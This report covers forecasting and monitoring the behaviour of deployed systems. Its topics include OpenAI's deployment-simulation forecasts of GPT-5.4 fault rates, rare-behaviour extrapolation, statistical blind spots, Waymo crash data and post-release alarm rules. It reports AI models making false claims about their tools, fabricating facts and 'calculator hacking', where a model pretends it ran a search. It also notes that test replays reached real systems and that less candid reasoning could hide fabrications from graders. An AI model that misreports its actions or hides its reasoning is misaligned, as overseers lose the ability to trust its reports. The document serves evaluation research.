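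The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The main forecast covered 20 faults in GPT-5.4. Seven of them appear below, with rates per 100,000 answers:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Size of error |
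|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | none |
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

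The error in the last column is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5× across its forecasts. With an error of that size, the predicted rate for a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The simplest alternative forecast is that the new model will have the same faults as the old one, at the same rates. Deployment simulation beat this forecast for 11 of the 20 faults, and had no advantage overall. It did better when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the simple forecast in 8 of 11 cases, and these large changes are the ones developers most need to be warned about.

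The team also compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Over three releases, 13 of the comparable rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual test predicted 7.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the table were therefore made blind, but not entirely before release. The team also corrected errors in the two rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made the comparison less favourable to the new method.

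### Faults found and missed

The method's best discovery and its worst forecast both concern calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single, fairly common fault, because they knew of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from that period. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled.

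The method also wrongly predicted a fall in disallowed sexual content when the team applied it retrospectively to GPT-5.2. The real rate had risen from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The users' messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from chance or the replay itself. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the biggest error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. A new forecast would have to confirm the improvement.

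The replayed conversations did look natural to the model. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Researchers outside a laboratory rarely have access to its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44× with WildChat, compared with 1.75× with recent private data. Predictions from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to settle a close comparison.

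### Tools, new uses and graders

Conversations are much harder to replay when the model uses tools, because files and websites change. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that records an AI agent's work and replays it using the model's stored responses. The software did not reuse the stored tool results, and only two of ten replays finished. In a separate check, a replay tried to connect to the real computer named in the recording.

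A replay that connects to live systems could cause the harm the tester wants to predict. In 2026, laboratories reported that tests they had believed were isolated had reached real systems, so testers need to check the test conditions as well as the results.

OpenAI's solution is to have a language model simulate the tool results. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees, the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, past tool results and read-only network services. A second model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had them. However, both models were based on GPT-5.4, and a different judge might still have told the sessions apart.

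Past conversations also lack the requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them. The releases in the study were closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work for a much more capable model. More recent conversations may help with gradual changes in use, but they cannot show how people will use a tool that does not yet exist.

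The grader's own errors distort the measured fault rate more when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 answers, and the grader catches all 10 but also flags one in every 10,000 good answers. The measured rate will be about 20 per 100,000, twice the true rate. If a new model halves the true rate, the measured rate will fall by only a quarter, to about 15.

Because the same grader measures the rate before and after release, the prediction can match the outcome even when both are wrong. Grading several of the 20 faults also depends on the model's chain of thought. For example, an answer counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the claim is false. If models' reasoning becomes less candid, both the predicted and observed rates could fall while the fabrications continue. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* cautions that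 agreement among the graders in Anthropic's tests may reflect shared assumptions, because most of them come from the same model family.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. A widely used model may handle billions of requests a day, so its users would encounter the failure regularly.

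In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from much smaller samples. They measure each request's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that an answer to it will show the behaviour, instead of recording whether a single answer is harmful. They can estimate p by generating many answers to the same request, or calculate the probability of one specified harmful answer directly from the model. A request that produces one safe answer may still have a p of one in 1,000.

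The chance of at least one harmful answer grows with the number of requests. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

Much of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate the top of the range. They convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

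They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. This is how the tail of a Gumbel distribution behaves, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values such as floods. If one request in n scores above ψ, then

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to a larger n.

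Suppose the most dangerous 1% of requests have a p of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 0.1% have a p of at least 0.1%. In this case, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91, when n rises from 100 to 1,000. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

| One request in | Has a p of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
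| 100,000 | 2.0% |

The last two rows are forecasts. A tester who had seen only 1,000 requests, each very unlikely to produce a harmful answer, would expect a group of 100,000 to include one that produces harmful answers about 2% of the time.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The requests sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The simpler method underestimated the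 risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

With only ten points, the line can change considerably between samples. It also can't reflect a kind of request that is far more dangerous than the rest but too rare to appear in the sample.

The experiments tested extrapolation from small samples of artificial requests to larger sets that stood in for real use. A language model wrote all the requests, and the samples and larger sets came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when real requests differ from those in the sample. They suggest drawing the sample from past use or a small trial release. This would help with ordinary users, but less with attackers, who can change their requests after seeing how the model responds.

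## Why predicted-versus-actual checks miss failures in high-dimensional systems

A predicted-versus-actual check compares a forecast with the outcome, as in paired trials of a robot or OpenAI's forecasts of fault rates. These checks are weaker for high-dimensional systems, whose behaviour depends on many variables at once. A driverless car's next move, for example, depends on the position and speed of everything nearby, the light, the road surface, the signs and its own earlier decisions. Most combinations of these never occur in a test, and some failures do not appear in the results that a tester compares.

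### More combinations than tests

Suppose 20 yes-or-no conditions affect a parcel robot, such as whether the belt is wet, whether the label is torn and whether the sun is shining into the camera. They can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. A tester who runs 10,000 trials without repeating a combination covers less than 1% of them. With 30 conditions there are more than a billion combinations, and the same 10,000 trials cover about 0.001%.

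Testing is less hopeless than it looks from these percentages, because few failures depend on the exact setting of all 20 conditions. If the robot fails whenever the belt is wet and the label is torn, a quarter of all combinations will trigger the failure. Eight well-chosen trials are enough to include every setting of every pair of conditions. If the tester sets each condition by tossing a coin, any particular setting of ten conditions will turn up about ten times in 10,000 trials.

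In ordinary use, troublesome conditions each occur in far fewer than half of cases. If each one occurs in 5% of cases, independently of the others, a failure that needs three of them together affects one case in 8,000. A random sample of 10,000 real cases has a 29% chance of missing it. If the failure needs four conditions, the chance of missing it is 94%. Laboratory tests can repeat rare conditions as often as needed, but only conditions that someone has thought of.

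### A good average can hide a total failure

A robot that normally succeeds 98% of the time may fail every time in one rare situation. If that situation makes up 0.1% of cases, it lowers the overall success rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small would take roughly 75,000 trials. A set of 60 paired trials has about a 6% chance of including the situation, and even if it did, the tester would probably record the result as an ordinary failure.

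Five trials in that situation would expose the problem, since a robot with a 98% success rate almost never fails five times in a row. But someone has to suspect the situation before they can test it or report it separately. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that the aggregate safety dashboards driverless-car companies publish can work as public relations and play down unusual cases.

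### 275 million miles

Road deaths are so rare that even an overall average is hard to measure. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The death rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of driving a mile without a death and C is the confidence required, the number of miles needed without a single death is

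n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, the US rate in 2013. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Cars that sometimes fail need much longer tests:

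| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

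The last row assumes that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. Showing that the cars' death rate was only 5% lower would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars. Another RAND page, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), adds that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars are on the road.

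Ten years later, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have driven about that far. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, some of them with nobody on board. An earlier update put its pace at more than four million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in early July.

At least one death occurred during those miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, on the news site tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and fell, and another car then hit and killed the rider. The article does not suggest that the Waymo was to blame, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed for 95% confidence rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Waymo says it has not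 driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

The miles also come from many versions of the software. At four million miles a week, a single version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million, and engineers would probably replace it before then.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 161 million miles are enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries, so an 82% reduction over 271 million miles is very unlikely to be luck. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares the results to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is working so well.

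A 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a similar reduction. It covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%.

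These averages also hide differences between cities and types of crash. In Austin, the IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a later period and leave out minor crashes. Across all cities, Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

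Some failures are missing from Waymo's comparison because it counts only crashes in which something struck the Waymo vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in October 2025. A routing error had sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash appears to fall outside the comparison.

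The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no Phoenix crashes connected with freeway construction. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that by November California regulators had called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard". By then, Waymo had paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones. The regulators' warning and the good injury record can both be correct because they concern different roads.

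### False alarms and missed changes

A company might try to avoid blind spots by monitoring everything it can measure. If it checks 1,000 quantities and flags any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, it will get about 50 false alarms even if nothing has changed. Checking combinations of variables adds many more. With 100 variables, the same threshold would produce about 250 false alarms from the 4,950 pairs and about 8,100 from the 161,700 groups of three.

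The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 quantities has a threshold of 0.005%. The chance of any false alarm is then about 5%, but real changes become harder to detect. The company can instead use one combined test, which squares each quantity's difference from its expected value, adds up the squares and checks whether the total is surprisingly large.

The table shows how often each method would detect a change in just one quantity, if the change is large enough for a test of that quantity alone to catch it 90% of the time. The calculation assumes that the quantities are independent and follow bell curves.

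| Quantities monitored | Separate tests with a stricter threshold | One combined test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 67% | 56% |
| 100 | 41% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 8% |

With 1,000 quantities, the combined test detects the change 8% of the time, barely more often than it raises a false alarm. The change is as large as before, but random variation in the other 999 quantities obscures it.

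More sophisticated tests have the same weakness. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) examines tests that compare two datasets using the similarity or distance between individual records. One popular measure, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is zero if the datasets' underlying distributions are the same and positive if they differ. The paper shows that these tests become less able to detect real differences as the number of variables grows, although many researchers had believed that they worked well with any number of variables.

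Reddi and colleagues traced part of this belief to how people had tested the methods. In some experiments, every added variable also differed between the two datasets, so the total difference grew with the number of variables. For a fairer test, they kept the amount of information that distinguishes the datasets constant, for example by shifting one variable and leaving all the added ones the same in both datasets.

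Under these conditions, the tests' power (their chance of detecting a real difference) fell in every example as the number of variables grew. Suppose two datasets follow bell curves and differ by one standard deviation in one of d variables. With a common setting of the method,

MMD² ≈ 1 / (e × (d + 2))

where e is about 2.718. This gives 0.0036 for 100 variables and 0.00037 for 1,000. The measure can still be estimated accurately, but it becomes very hard to tell from zero. Reddi and colleagues describe their work as a first step that does not settle the question completely.

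A test can also fail because it barely responds to the kind of change that occurred. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) examines a test of whether two large groups of variables are related. When every pair of variables is uncorrelated but the groups have a more complicated relationship, the test reports a relationship no more often than it would if the groups were unrelated.

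Having many variables can sometimes make a failure easier to detect. If a fault slightly shifts all 1,000 of a system's readings, a combined test may detect a change too small to see in any single reading, because each one adds evidence. Failures are hardest to detect when they affect only a few variables and nobody knows which.

### Models that agree until they are used

More data would help with all the problems described so far, but it does not always help when two different models make the same predictions for every case the tester can check.

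Two errors in a simulator can cancel out. Suppose a real parcel weighs 2.4 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.5 on the belt, but the simulator uses 2.0 kg and 0.6. The force needed to keep the parcel sliding at a steady speed is friction coefficient × mass × gravity, which is 11.8 newtons in both cases. A thousand trials of slow pushing would reveal neither error. But lifting the parcel takes 23.5 newtons in reality and 19.6 in the simulator, so a robot grip tuned in simulation may be too weak.

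*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes this problem in models of groundwater, minerals and climate. More than one model can produce the same output, and errors can cancel out unnoticed. Comparing predictions with observations can therefore show that something is wrong, but not that the model is right.

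Scientists often check a model by adjusting it to fit half of their data and then comparing it with the other half. If the second comparison goes badly, they usually adjust the model again, so the test becomes part of the tuning. Even a model that fits all past observations may fail later, because small errors grow over longer periods or because the conditions change.

In machine learning, the same training process routinely produces many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this "underspecification" in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, which determines things such as the network's starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images,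 but their accuracy varied much more on images altered in ways such as pixelation.

A developer who had trained just one copy would not have known whether it was one of the better ones. A larger ordinary test set would not have helped, because all the copies passed. Developers can train several copies and compare them under the conditions expected in use. If the copies disagree, the training data does not determine how the system should behave there. Agreement is less informative, since all the copies may share the same mistake.

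### Outcomes that nobody sees

A predicted-versus-actual check also needs an actual result, and people see only the result of the action taken. Suppose a parcel robot declines to pick up 100 of 1,000 parcels, leaving them to a person, and sorts 882 of the other 900 correctly, or 98%. If it had tried the 100 it declined, its success rate over all 1,000 would have been between 88.2% (all 100 failed) and 98.2% (all 100 sorted correctly), and further analysis of the 900 cannot narrow that range.

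The depot can make the robot attempt a random sample of the parcels it would normally decline. This is easy to justify with parcels but much harder with patients or loan applicants, where a wrong decision may cause serious harm.

Acting on a prediction can also make the prediction look wrong. Suppose a hospital's warning system estimates that each of 1,000 patients has a 20% risk of getting worse overnight. Nurses watch these patients closely, and only 5% get worse. The risk may have been 20%, with the nurses preventing three-quarters of the cases, or it may have been 5% all along, with the system overestimating it. The predicted and actual figures are the same either way, so comparing them can't show whether the hospital should keep the system or switch it off.

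A system can also produce data that seem to confirm its own mistakes. Suppose two sorting lines each damage 2% of parcels, but a prediction system wrongly rates line A as riskier, so staff inspect 900 parcels from line A and 100 from line B. They find 18 damaged parcels on A and two on B. If the developers retrain the system on the number of damaged parcels found, line A will look nine times as bad as line B. Dividing by the number of inspections would correct this, but only if staff choose the parcels on each line at random and someone records how many they inspect.

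A deployed system may also change how people behave around it. Drivers may learn that a robotaxi always gives way, and customers may learn which phrases get a refund from a chatbot. Tests run before deployment can't include these reactions, because people have not yet adapted to the system.

### Why a model need not match everything

Oreskes and colleagues conclude that "verification and validation of numerical models of natural systems is impossible". This is a serious objection to the idea that a test can prove a model true, but a weaker one to a limited claim, such as that a robot will sort at least 98% of a depot's March parcels correctly. A random sample of those parcels can support that claim even if the simulator used in training models friction incorrectly.

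The disagreement is partly about the word "validation". Rykiel (1996), writing about ecological models, found that some scientists called validation essential and others called it impossible. Oreskes and colleagues object mainly to using the word to mean that a model accurately represents real-world processes. Model builders often want something more modest. In *Validating Idealized Models*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg points out that scientists deliberately simplify many models without ever intending them to be literally true, so the usual theory of how evidence confirms a hypothesis is a poor guide to judging them.

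*Verification, Calibration and Validation*, a teaching text from Delft University of Technology, explains that a model needs to be accurate only for the part of the system and the question that its users care about. A parcel simulator does not have to reproduce the printing on a box unless the printing affects where the robot grips it. This greatly reduces the number of variables to check, but the developer has to decide in advance which ones matter, and a variable wrongly left out will not appear in any comparison.

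Many variables also move together. Most of the variation in readings from a hundred temperature sensors in one room may come from the heating, the sunlight and an open door. A tester who monitors those three causes, or a few combinations of readings that reflect them, has far fewer chances of a false alarm and more power to detect a change than one who checks every sensor separately. Physical systems also often behave similarly under similar conditions. A robot that can grip boxes weighing 2.0 kg and 2.2 kg can nearly always grip one weighing 2.1 kg, so testers don't need to try every weight.

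This kind of reasoning is less safe with neural networks, because a small change in the input can sometimes produce a very different output. For example, a language model can answer one question correctly and fail an almost identical one. The structure also has to hold in the conditions that matter. If one sensor in the room catches fire, its reading will no longer follow the others, and a summary based on their usual pattern may hide the difference.

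### Searching for failures

Testers do not have to wait for rare events to happen. In a simulator they can make dangerous situations common and then correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling. If a run x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test, and I(x) is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, the estimated crash rate over n runs is

estimate = (1/n) Σ I(x) × p(x) / q(x)

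Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously once in every 10,000 encounters, and the car crashes only when this happens. The tester includes the cut-in in half of 1,000 simulated encounters, and 50 of them end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the cut-in's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 100,000 encounters. With ordinary traffic, the tester would need about five million encounters to see 50 crashes.

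Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to driverless cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. They trained the simulated vehicles around a test car to make dangerous moves when these were most likely to reveal a weakness. To make this training practical, they used only the safety-critical moments of driving. They also tested a real car on physical tracks, where it responded to simulated traffic. The method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

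A speed-up of that size could reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator's model of real traffic. If drivers actually cut in once in every 2,000 encounters, the true crash rate in the example is five times the estimate, and running more simulations will not correct the error. The search also can't find events that the simulator can't represent, so a simulator without roadworks would never have revealed a problem with construction zones.

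Developers can also start from accidents that have already happened. Waymo describes a simulation study that reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the situations that kill people now, but it is less useful for situations that people handle easily and a computer does not, because those rarely appear in records of human crashes.

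Finding a failure is useful even if developers can't reliably estimate how often it occurs. They can reproduce it on a test track, fix the system and keep the case for testing later versions. Finding no failures is harder to interpret, since the search may have missed the conditions under which the system fails.

### Why weather forecasts are easier to check

The atmosphere is a very complex system, yet people learn a great deal by comparing forecasts with outcomes every day. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes models that solve equations at about half a billion points at each time step. It reports that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

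Weather forecasters have several advantages over someone testing a driverless car or a medical system. They learn the outcome within days. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measure it all over the world, whatever the forecast was. A service that checks tomorrow's temperature at 5,000 stations gets about 1.8 million comparisons a year, although neighbouring stations often share the same error. The forecast also has no effect on the weather, even though a hurricane warning may empty a city.

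Long-range climate projections concern the same atmosphere as weather forecasts, but a projection for 2100 can't be checked against the outcome for decades. Scientists therefore have to rely more on physics and on how well the models reproduce the past.

Daily checks are also less informative about unprecedented events, which matters more as forecasters adopt AI models that learn from past weather. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet, some on the full historical record and some with the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) removed. They then used each version to forecast category 5 storms.

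All versions of the weather model were about equally accurate for global weather overall, but the version trained on no storms above category 2 could not accurately forecast the category 5 storms. Comparing only the overall scores would not have revealed this difference.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports that several leading AI models did worse on record-breaking weather than a conventional physics-based model, even though AI models often beat conventional ones on standard measures of accuracy. A conventional model can also be wrong about extremes, but its equations still apply when the temperature passes the previous record.

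In the cyclone experiment, Sun and colleagues also tested a model after removing strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data. The model retained some ability to forecast category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A model may therefore be able to predict an event that is unprecedented in one place if its training data include enough examples from another.

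## Comparing deployed behaviour with real conditions over time

The operator of a robot, a medical system or a driverless car, unlike a weather service, has to arrange to compare predictions with outcomes, and has good reason to keep doing so after release. A test before release covers one version of the system during one period. Its result can go out of date as users learn how the system reacts, the surroundings change and engineers replace the software.

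A software change can make a deployed system behave worse even when the conditions around it stay the same. Waymo released a new version of the software for its driverless cars on 20 August 2025, and within five weeks the software had caused some of them to drive past stopped school buses.

### Predictions, shadow running and staged release

Before release, the developer should define failure and record the failure rate it expects, with a confidence interval, both overall and for each important slice. OpenAI's researchers similarly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

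The next step is shadow running, in which the system receives live inputs and the developer records its outputs without acting on them. For example, a new parcel-sorting policy can choose a grip for each parcel while the old policy still moves the arm. This shows whether the new policy can keep up with the belt and where the two policies disagree. The disagreements are good cases for a person to examine.

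If the new policy chooses a different grip from the one the robot used, nobody learns whether the new grip would have held. The problem is harder in traffic, because braking slightly earlier changes what the drivers behind do next. Waymo addresses part of this problem by simulating what would have happened if the trained specialist in a test car had not taken over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts simulated crashes as well as real ones, so the accuracy of its count depends on how well the simulator predicts other drivers' reactions.

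The system then begins to act, at first on a small share of cases. In a new city, Waymo starts with a specialist in the car, then carries only its own employees with no specialist present, and later opens to the public. In Dallas, it opened to people on an interest list in February 2026 and to everyone in August, after nearly 150,000 people had ridden.

Monitoring detects a fault only after it has done some harm, and a staged release limits how much. Suppose a fault in a robot's new policy raises its failure rate by one percentage point, detection takes five days and withdrawal takes another two. A depot that handles 10,000 parcels a day would have 0.01 × 10,000 × 7 = 700 extra failures, or 35 if the new policy handled only 5% of the parcels. If staff label 200 parcels a day, detection takes the same time in both cases, because 5% of the traffic is 500 parcels a day, more than staff label.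 A small release does not replace testing beforehand when a single failure could kill someone.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

After release, the operator should log what the system received, what it did and what happened as a result, along with the software version. Inputs are the easiest of these to monitor because nobody has to judge them.

One common measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI). If eᵢ is the expected share of cases in category i and aᵢ is the actual share,

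PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

By convention, a population stability index above 0.25 counts as a large change. If soft bags rise from 5% to 30% of a depot's parcels and boxes make up the rest, the index is 0.52. That change matters for a robot that handles bags less reliably than boxes. But the index would also be 0.52 if white boxes rose from 5% to 30% and brown boxes made up the rest, which might not affect the robot at all.

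Outcomes can also get worse while the inputs stay the same. If the rubber pads on a gripper wear down, the camera images and the policy's choice of grips don't change, but more parcels slip. Monitoring the policy's inputs and outputs would not detect the problem. Similarly, only a comparison with doctors' decisions showed that Watson for Oncology's advice in South Korea had gone out of date.

Outcomes often arrive late, and some never arrive. A customer may report a crushed parcel a week later or not bother, and a cancer patient's survival takes years to measure. In the meantime, operators can use earlier and more frequent events. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* explains that minor collisions are much more common than severe ones, so 6.1 million miles with trained specialists on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. But a change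 that prevents minor collisions may not prevent deaths. Operators should check later whether the early measure predicted the serious outcomes, and follow up a random sample of the cases with no recorded outcome.

Detailed logs also raise privacy concerns, because a robotaxi films pedestrians without their consent and a hospital's records describe its patients. An operator can keep full records for only a sample of cases, delete those records after a fixed period, and store only counts for the other cases. But engineers who later discover a fault may then have no record of how it began.

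### Choosing which cases to label

People can check only a small share of cases, so it makes sense to label two samples. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. A sample of suspect cases, such as those where a robot hesitated or a customer complained, finds more failures for the same amount of work.

The operator can't simply add the two together. Suppose the depot's software marks 500 of its 10,000 daily parcels as suspect. Staff label 100 of these and find 20 failures, then label 100 of the others and find one. Pooling them gives a failure rate of 21 in 200, or 10.5%. Weighting each group by its share of all parcels gives

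0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

Even the weighted estimate is imprecise, because most of the traffic is represented by a single failure.

If each case takes two minutes to label, one person can label a daily random sample of 200 in a little under seven hours. A slice that makes up 2% of parcels contributes only about four cases a day to that sample, or 120 a month, so the operator may need to sample it more heavily.

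### Detecting that a failure rate has doubled

Suppose the predicted failure rate is 1%, the true rate is 2%, and staff label 200 random cases a day. On the first day, they expect two failures and find about four. This is weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, because four or more failures would occur on one day in seven even if the true rate were 1%. After five days, they expect 10 failures and find about 20. If the prediction were right, the chance of finding 20 or more in 1,000 cases would be about 0.3%.

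That probability applies to an operator who planned to look once, after five days. Most operators look every day, and each look adds another chance of a false alarm. If they investigate any day with five or more failures and the true failure rate is 1%, they will investigate on 5.2% of days, but the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five days and 80% over thirty. Testing the running total instead does not solve the problem, because a fixed 5% threshold with no end date is certain to produce a false alarm eventually.

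A sequential test allows for repeated looks. The best-known version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. Here they are the predicted 1% and the 2% that the operator wants to detect. After n cases with k failures, the likelihood ratio is

L = (0.02 / 0.01)ᵏ × (0.98 / 0.99)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each failure doubles L, and each success lowers it by about 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that L will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. With 20 failures in 1,000 cases, L is about 50, so an alarm set to trigger at 20 would have gone off. If the true rate is 2% from the start, L reaches 20 in a little over four days on average.

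The longer the system runs at the predicted rate, the more slowly this test detects a later increase, because L keeps shrinking. After ten days at the predicted rate, L is typically about 0.002, and a doubling of the rate that begins on day 11 takes about 12 days to detect. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this delay by resetting L to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With a threshold of 1,000, the chart would detect the doubling in about eight days, but it would also give a false alarm roughly once every several years.

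### Deciding in advance what an alarm will do

An alarm is useless if nobody acts on it. The operator should decide before release who will respond and what they will do, since it is tempting to explain away a bad result when a withdrawal would cost money. For the depot, the rules might be:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| L reaches 20 | An engineer examines the failures within one working day |
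| L reaches 1,000, or one slice clearly fails | The robot stops handling the affected kind of parcel |
| The robot injures someone | The depot withdraws the robot until an inquiry ends |

The person responsible for the response needs the authority to restrict the system without first having to persuade the sales department. Frequent false alarms are also dangerous because staff learn to ignore alarms, so the thresholds should produce no more alarms than staff can investigate.

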